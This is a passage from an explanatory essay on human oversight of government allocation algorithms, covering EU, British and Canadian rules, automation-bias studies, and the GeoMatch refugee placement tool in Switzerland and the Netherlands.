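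The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, dates the amending regulation to 8 July, and Cooley, another law firm, reports that it entered into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. A school assignment or housing tool would normally be a stand-alone system. Older systems may have longer, because the 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

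The amendments could also make it easier to test for discrimination. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An agency can't easily check whether its algorithm disadvantages an ethnic group if it has no lawful way to record who belongs to that group.

### Britain and Canada

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most cases if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A general ban, with narrow exceptions, remains only for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

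The EU and British approaches differ mainly in when a person becomes involved. Under the EU's approach, an authority needs a specific justification to leave humans out of a decision. Under the British one, it can usually do so if a human is available to review the decision afterwards. Later review works well for correcting errors, but it is less useful to a new doctor who dislikes the region that the UK's allocation system has given her, because running the same list again with the same random ranks would give her the same region.

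Canada requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. A government directive on automated decision-making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, which avoids the argument over whether a recommendation counts as a decision. Departments fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects on people could be. A computer may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. However, each department assesses its own systems and has a reason to rate their effects as mild.

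### What the rules leave open

A ministry could follow all of these oversight rules and still make the compelled move described earlier, in which one woman loses 3 points of welfare and ten other people gain 0.4 each. It could publish its formula, test it for ethnic bias, assess the effect on fundamental rights and train an official to override it. It could also explain clearly to the woman that the others would gain more in total than she would lose.

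The official could stop the move, but the rules on oversight wouldn't settle whether she should. If her job is to check that the output is logical and the software is working, she'll find nothing wrong, because the total is higher. To overrule the output, she would need another standard, such as a right to remain in one's home, and the authority to apply it.

A few rules restrict what an authority may aim for. The AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, in which people are treated worse because of how they behaved in an unrelated setting. The treaties on freedom of residence limit forced moves, and discrimination law can rule out some criteria, as the Danish tenants argued. EU law also limits the reasons for which a government may restrict where refugees live.

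The substitute teachers won for a similar reason. Italy's constitution requires competition for public jobs, and the Corte di Cassazione took this to mean that better-ranked candidates come first, so the ministry couldn't set aside their rank to speed up the procedure. The court didn't rely on the GDPR or on the Council of State's three principles. The GDPR and the AI Act contain no comparable rule for refugee placement, and leave governments to decide how much a refugee's own wishes should count against the number of jobs.

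## Whether human oversight works in practice

An official with the legal power to change a placement also needs to know when to use it. Suppose an allocation algorithm recommends sending Carl to South. The official reviewing his case might object for several reasons, and each requires something different from her.

| What oversight should do | What could be wrong in Carl's case | What the officer needs |
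|---|---|---|
| Catch wrong predictions | His chance of a job in South is 0.15, not 0.35 | A better forecast than the model's |
| Add facts the data lack | He looks after a sick brother in Centre | A conversation with Carl, or a good file |
| Protect rights | He refuses to go | A rule that makes his refusal count |
| Question the objective | The system counts jobs and nothing else | Authority over the system as well as the case |

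Officers seem good at adding facts. They sometimes catch wrong predictions, mostly when they have information of their own. They can protect a right only if the rules recognise it. An officer who handles one case at a time is also poorly placed to question the algorithm's objective.

### What the 97 per cent means

When officers nearly always follow a computer's recommendations, the reason may be automation bias, or the officers may be careful and the recommendations sensible. The Swiss trial helps separate these explanations because the software drew about half of its recommendations at random and the officers didn't know which. Bansak and colleagues report that officers followed 97.3 per cent of the random recommendations and 96.5 per cent of GeoMatch's. With about 1,000 cases in each group, officers overrode roughly 27 random recommendations and 35 of GeoMatch's, a difference that could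 easily be due to chance.

A random canton still met the quotas, so accepting one wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the officers weren't distinguishing cantons with good job prospects from the rest, or they would have rejected more of the random ones. They had little information, since the normal procedure uses records and involves no personal contact with the refugees.

Many of the officers' written explanations for the few overrides mentioned family ties, the rules on family reunification, or medical needs that required a particular canton. In these cases the officers supplied facts that the models didn't have.

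During the pandemic, GeoMatch's rankings stopped predicting employment, but there is no sign that officers trusted the tool less. The trial's figures imply that they followed about 98 per cent of its recommendations in 2020 and 2021, slightly more than the 95.6 per cent they followed in 2022 and 2023. They could hardly have known that the rankings were failing, because even across the whole trial, employment in the two groups was almost the same for the first year. Someone watching new arrivals would not have seen the tool's benefits.

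A direct test of automation bias would need recommendations known to be wrong. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans and counting how many the screeners miss. A placement agency could occasionally recommend sending a person to a town that lacks the clinic she needs according to her file, and cancel the placement if the officer approved it.

### Experiments with officials

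The classic evidence for automation bias comes from a flight simulator experiment. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some volunteers a computer aid that was usually right. These volunteers missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring.

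Officials don't always behave this way. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a Swiss trial of software that predicted which training or job scheme would most help each unemployed person. In the pilot offices, a randomly selected half of the caseworkers received the predictions but could still choose any scheme. They largely ignored the software, so the experiment couldn't show whether following the predictions would have helped anyone. Unlike the placement officers, these caseworkers dealt with their clients directly and probably had their own ideas about what would help.

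In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared how people responded to similar advice from an algorithm and a human expert. In three experiments, including one with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In another of the three, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud checks had made them more alert. These results are evidence against the idea that people trust algorithms more than human experts, but people may also accept an expert's advice without checking it.

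The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score, and for a time it displayed some scores incorrectly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had details from the caller that were independent of the score.

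A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared people and algorithms more directly. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a risk assessment in some cases, chosen at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) found that the assessments didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but that letting the algorithm decide alone would have been worse. This result may not apply to placement, because a court's yes-or-no decisions are simpler than sharing out places among thousands of people.

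Officials seem more likely to correct a computer's recommendation when they have information it lacks. Even then, their corrections can do more harm than good if most recommendations are right. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommended placements are wrong. An officer who spots 60 per cent of them corrects 30. If she also mistakes 4 per cent of the 950 good placements for errors, she spoils 38. This risk is much lower when officers act on a clear fact, such as a sick brother in another town, than when they act on a hunch about the job market.

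### GeoMatch in the Netherlands

The Dutch asylum reception agency, COA, has been working with GeoMatch's developers since 2021. It wants to use the tool to decide which of 35 labour market regions refugees with a residence permit should move to. The government's public Algorithm Register describes the process in *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024). GeoMatch suggests the three regions where a person is most likely to find work. A COA employee reviews the suggestions, considers other factors such as the person's social network and wishes, and chooses a region. If the employee departs from the advice, COA records the reason. Every month, COA checks how often staff follow the advice and whether there are signs of discrimination.

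The developers have made the same commitment. Stanford HAI's *Using Machine Learning To Help Refugees Succeed* (2023) reports that nobody on the GeoMatch team thinks the tool should operate without human oversight, and that placement officers will still make the final decisions.

*GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring account. The researchers, most of them at Utrecht University, worked with journalists to obtain 35 documents through freedom of information requests. Before GeoMatch, the employee who interviewed a refugee drafted a recommendation for a region, which gave them a lot of influence. Under the new procedure, the employee sees GeoMatch's three suggestions before drafting anything and can add up to three more. Someone else then chooses from the combined list.

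Employees can't see which characteristics influenced the suggestions. The technical documentation contains charts that would help, but COA agreed with the developers not to give them to staff. COA's stated reason was that focusing on individual predictions would present "an incomplete picture of what COA is trying to achieve". Employees therefore can't explain a suggestion to a refugee or identify a flaw in it. Refugees have no direct say in the final choice, and their wishes can be overridden even when an employee supports them. On its website, COA briefly explains that a computer estimates refugees' chances of finding work, but says little about how, or about whether they can opt out.

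The article by Alajak and his colleague Koen Leurs supports the claim that the procedure has weakened human oversight. The person who met the refugee no longer writes the only recommendation, and the person who decides may never have spoken to her. The article doesn't support their public statement, in Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, that human oversight "is eliminated altogether", because it describes one employee who can add regions and another who makes the final choice. Alajak and Leurs relied on documents and didn't interview caseworkers, so they can't say how often staff add a region of their own or how often the final decision-maker chooses one of those regions.

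### What a Dutch caseworker can't see

An employee who looks at three suggested regions can't tell what GeoMatch counts as success. According to Alajak and colleagues, the documentation defines success as any paid work in the first year after moving into a home, so a single day is enough. The model also excludes past refugees who later moved to another region, although about 20 per cent do. It therefore learns little from placements that went badly enough for people to leave.

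For families, GeoMatch estimates the chance that at least one person finds work. If two adults have independent chances p and q of finding work, the family's score is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose a husband's chance is 0.6 and his wife's is 0.2, so the score is 0.68. Raising his chance by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the score, but raising hers by 0.1 adds 0.04. The system therefore gives her prospects half as much influence as his on where they live. The Swiss version averages the two predictions, so it would give both the same influence. An employee looking at a list of regions would not see this difference.

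Alajak told Utrecht University that people with few opportunities end up in places where their prospects are already poor. Maximising total employment can have this effect. Suppose one refugee has a 0.6 chance of work in a thriving region and 0.4 in a struggling one, while another has 0.2 and 0.1. The optimiser sends the stronger candidate to the thriving region and the weaker one to the struggling region, for a total of 0.7 instead of 0.6. If the weaker candidate's chances were 0.3 and 0.05, it would swap the two placements. The documents don't include actual placements, so they can't show which pattern is more common. The employee can't see the pattern either, because it appears only when someone compares many cases.

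The researchers also object that age, marital status, language and country of origin influence the predictions much more than work experience does. This matters for discrimination, but it is weaker evidence about where people are placed, because a characteristic that raises a person's chances equally in all 35 regions could dominate the predictions without changing any placements. They infer that the model favours men from the prominence of a variable called "male" and the absence of one called "female". But a yes-or-no variable for being male already records who is female, and the charts don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction, only how much it matters.

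There are stronger grounds for concern about ethnicity. The consultancy Berenschot warned in March 2024 that country of birth and language can act as proxies for ethnic origin. According to a footnote in the developers' report, GeoMatch would save the Dutch state an estimated 5.3 million euros a year, or 4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. Alajak and colleagues take this as evidence that ethnic profiling is central to the business case. However, COA uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check for discrimination, according to the Algorithm Register. Someone calculated the value of those predictors, but that doesn't prove that COA uses them.

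COA hasn't stopped the project. Alajak and colleagues describe it as in a trial phase since 2025, and the agency expects GeoMatch eventually to help place more than 35,000 refugees a year. Winters's *WHO PICKS YOUR TOWN?*, a blog post hostile to the tool, reports that a Stanford update from March 2026 described the Dutch pilot as still under way. But politicians may decide GeoMatch's future before there is enough evidence to judge it. VNG's *Uitvoeringsscan gevolgen afschaffen huisvestingstaakstelling op inburgering* (2025), a study by the association of Dutch municipalities, examines a plan to end COA's role in matching refugees to municipalities, though the plan had no start date.

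### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks the problem goes beyond badly designed procedures. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee public algorithms and argued that the evidence doesn't show people can do what the policies ask. As a result, governments can more easily adopt flawed or controversial systems by pointing to an official who is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official instead of answering for the system.

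In the Dutch procedure, an employee who rejects GeoMatch's advice records why, but the register doesn't mention a similar record for employees who accept it. That gives employees a small incentive to agree. If a placement turns out badly, COA can say that an employee made the decision, even though that employee couldn't see how GeoMatch produced its suggestion.

Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. COA would have to defend counting one day's work as success before anyone lost a placement because of it.

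Staff in Allegheny County did respond to errors, which counts against the more sweeping version of Green's argument. The Swiss overrides also illustrate that reviewing a system in advance can't reveal that a particular refugee has a sick brother. Green's proposal can accommodate both points, since he would let agencies rely on human review once they had shown that it works. But an agency may be able to show this only by using the system. The Swiss evidence came from a trial, so approval would have to come in stages, starting with limited tests.

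Democratic approval also offers limited protection to people with little political power. Most newly arrived refugees can't vote in national elections, and voters may like a system because it sends refugees elsewhere. Denmark's elected parliament approved its law on "parallel societies" after public debate. Institutional oversight needs limits on what a majority can approve, such as the rights discussed earlier. Without them, it could give a harmful objective more legitimacy than a careless official could.

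Delay can also do harm. If the Swiss results are right, some refugees lose months of work for every year spent reviewing a good placement tool. This is a reason to review simple, reversible systems quickly, but a weaker reason to hurry when a mistake could keep someone in the wrong town for years.

### When departing from the rule helps

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, study the timing of overrides. In their model, a caseworker can make only a limited number of overrides, perhaps because managers object to frequent exceptions or few better places are available. Two homeless households arrive in each period, and the rule gives the better housing to whichever is worse off. The caseworker can override the rule and give the better housing to the other household if that household would gain more from it.

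Let V(t, k) be the highest total welfare she can expect with t periods left and k overrides. She should use an override now if the gain is at least

V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

which is how much she would lose by having one override fewer later.

Suppose an official has two periods left and one override. In each period, there is a 50% chance that the rule already helps the household that would gain more, so an override adds nothing. Otherwise, an override is equally likely to gain 2 points or 10. Saving it for the last period is therefore worth 3 points on average (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10), so in the first period she should pass up a gain of 2 but take a gain of 10. If every worthwhile override gained exactly 6 points, the average would still be 3, but she should use hers at the first opportunity. Passing up a gain makes sense only when a much larger one might be available later.

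Doubling all the gains also doubles an ideal caseworker's threshold, so her decisions stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a wide class of distributions. How often she departs from the rule depends on how the gains are spread, not on their size. A low override rate could mean that exceptions do little good or that a caseworker is saving them for emergencies, so an agency can't judge its staff by the rate alone.

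The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual rule more often when people had recently left scarce housing, and less often when it was full. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year. This resembles people spending a budget, but the researchers note that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. The researchers also had to infer the usual rule from past decisions, so some apparent overrides may be cases where they inferred it incorrectly.

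The model assumes that caseworkers know how much each household would gain, which the experiments leave in doubt. It also defines a good override as one that raises total welfare, so the ideal caseworker moves help away from the neediest household. With a tool like GeoMatch, the roles would usually be reversed, with the software maximising the total and the officer making exceptions to protect individuals.

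An override budget makes little sense for that kind of exception. If an agency allowed 30 overrides a year, and 30 people with sick relatives had used them by October, it would have to refuse the next person with an equally good claim. Monitoring how often staff follow the advice, as COA does, could create an unofficial budget if managers treat departures as mistakes. It would be better to exclude exceptions based on rights or medical needs from any target, and to limit only those based on an officer's own forecast.

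### Oversight above the case officer

Someone has to examine the objective before the system starts placing people. In Switzerland, the migration authority chose which outcome to maximise, and its board approved the trial after consulting the cantons. The researchers' early warning about the pandemic shows that a review can identify a real risk before anyone sees the results. In the Netherlands, Berenschot and the accounting firm Deloitte both reviewed GeoMatch, but neither review stopped it. Deloitte's audit left out some key safeguards, and the project's list of partners didn't include refugees or the Dutch Refugee Council. Nobody seems to have tested whether prior approval leads to better placements, so the main argument for it is that a caseworker can't change the objective later.

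The evidence for auditing outcomes by group is better. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an American algorithm that selected patients for extra medical care. It predicted how much patients would cost as a proxy for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors had some say in who joined the programme, but their choices made up for only a small part of the bias that the audit found.

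Such audits need a lot of data. In the Swiss trial, the estimated effect for all 2,000 cases was accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Only 16 per cent of the adults were women, so an estimate for women alone would be accurate only to within about 5 points. The tool could lower women's employment by several points without the trial detecting it. COA would have far more cases, but its monthly checks can't show who found work within a year until that year has passed. Until then, COA can check only where different groups are being sent.

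An appeal can correct an individual placement if the person who hears it can change the result. The Italian teachers got theirs corrected only after going to court and waiting three years. A refugee needs an answer before she moves, since by the time a court rules she may have a job and friends in the wrong town. She also needs grounds for an appeal, which are hard to find if even the employee who interviewed her doesn't know why the software suggested a region.

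Appeals also need spare places, because otherwise moving Carl to Centre may mean moving someone else out. The Swiss officers overrode about 3 per cent of recommendations, which suggests holding back around 30 places in every 1,000. That's a rough guide, since refugees might appeal more often than officials override recommendations on their behalf.

Finally, someone must be able to switch the system off. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, described by Alajak and colleagues, authorities using flawed risk models wrongly accused more than 43,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. The government resigned only after many families had been ruined. Courts can stop a system, but only after someone sues. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted the use of SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting fraud, because the law behind it didn't adequately protect people's privacy.

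An agency can act sooner if it decides in advance what would make it stop using GeoMatch. A sensible criterion would compare employment among the people GeoMatch places with employment among a group the agency still places in the old way. Without that group, the agency could blame the tool for a fall in employment caused by a recession, or fail to notice that the tool had stopped helping while employment rose for other reasons. Keeping the old procedure running for some cases would also make it easy to stop, because staff could return everyone else to it the next day.
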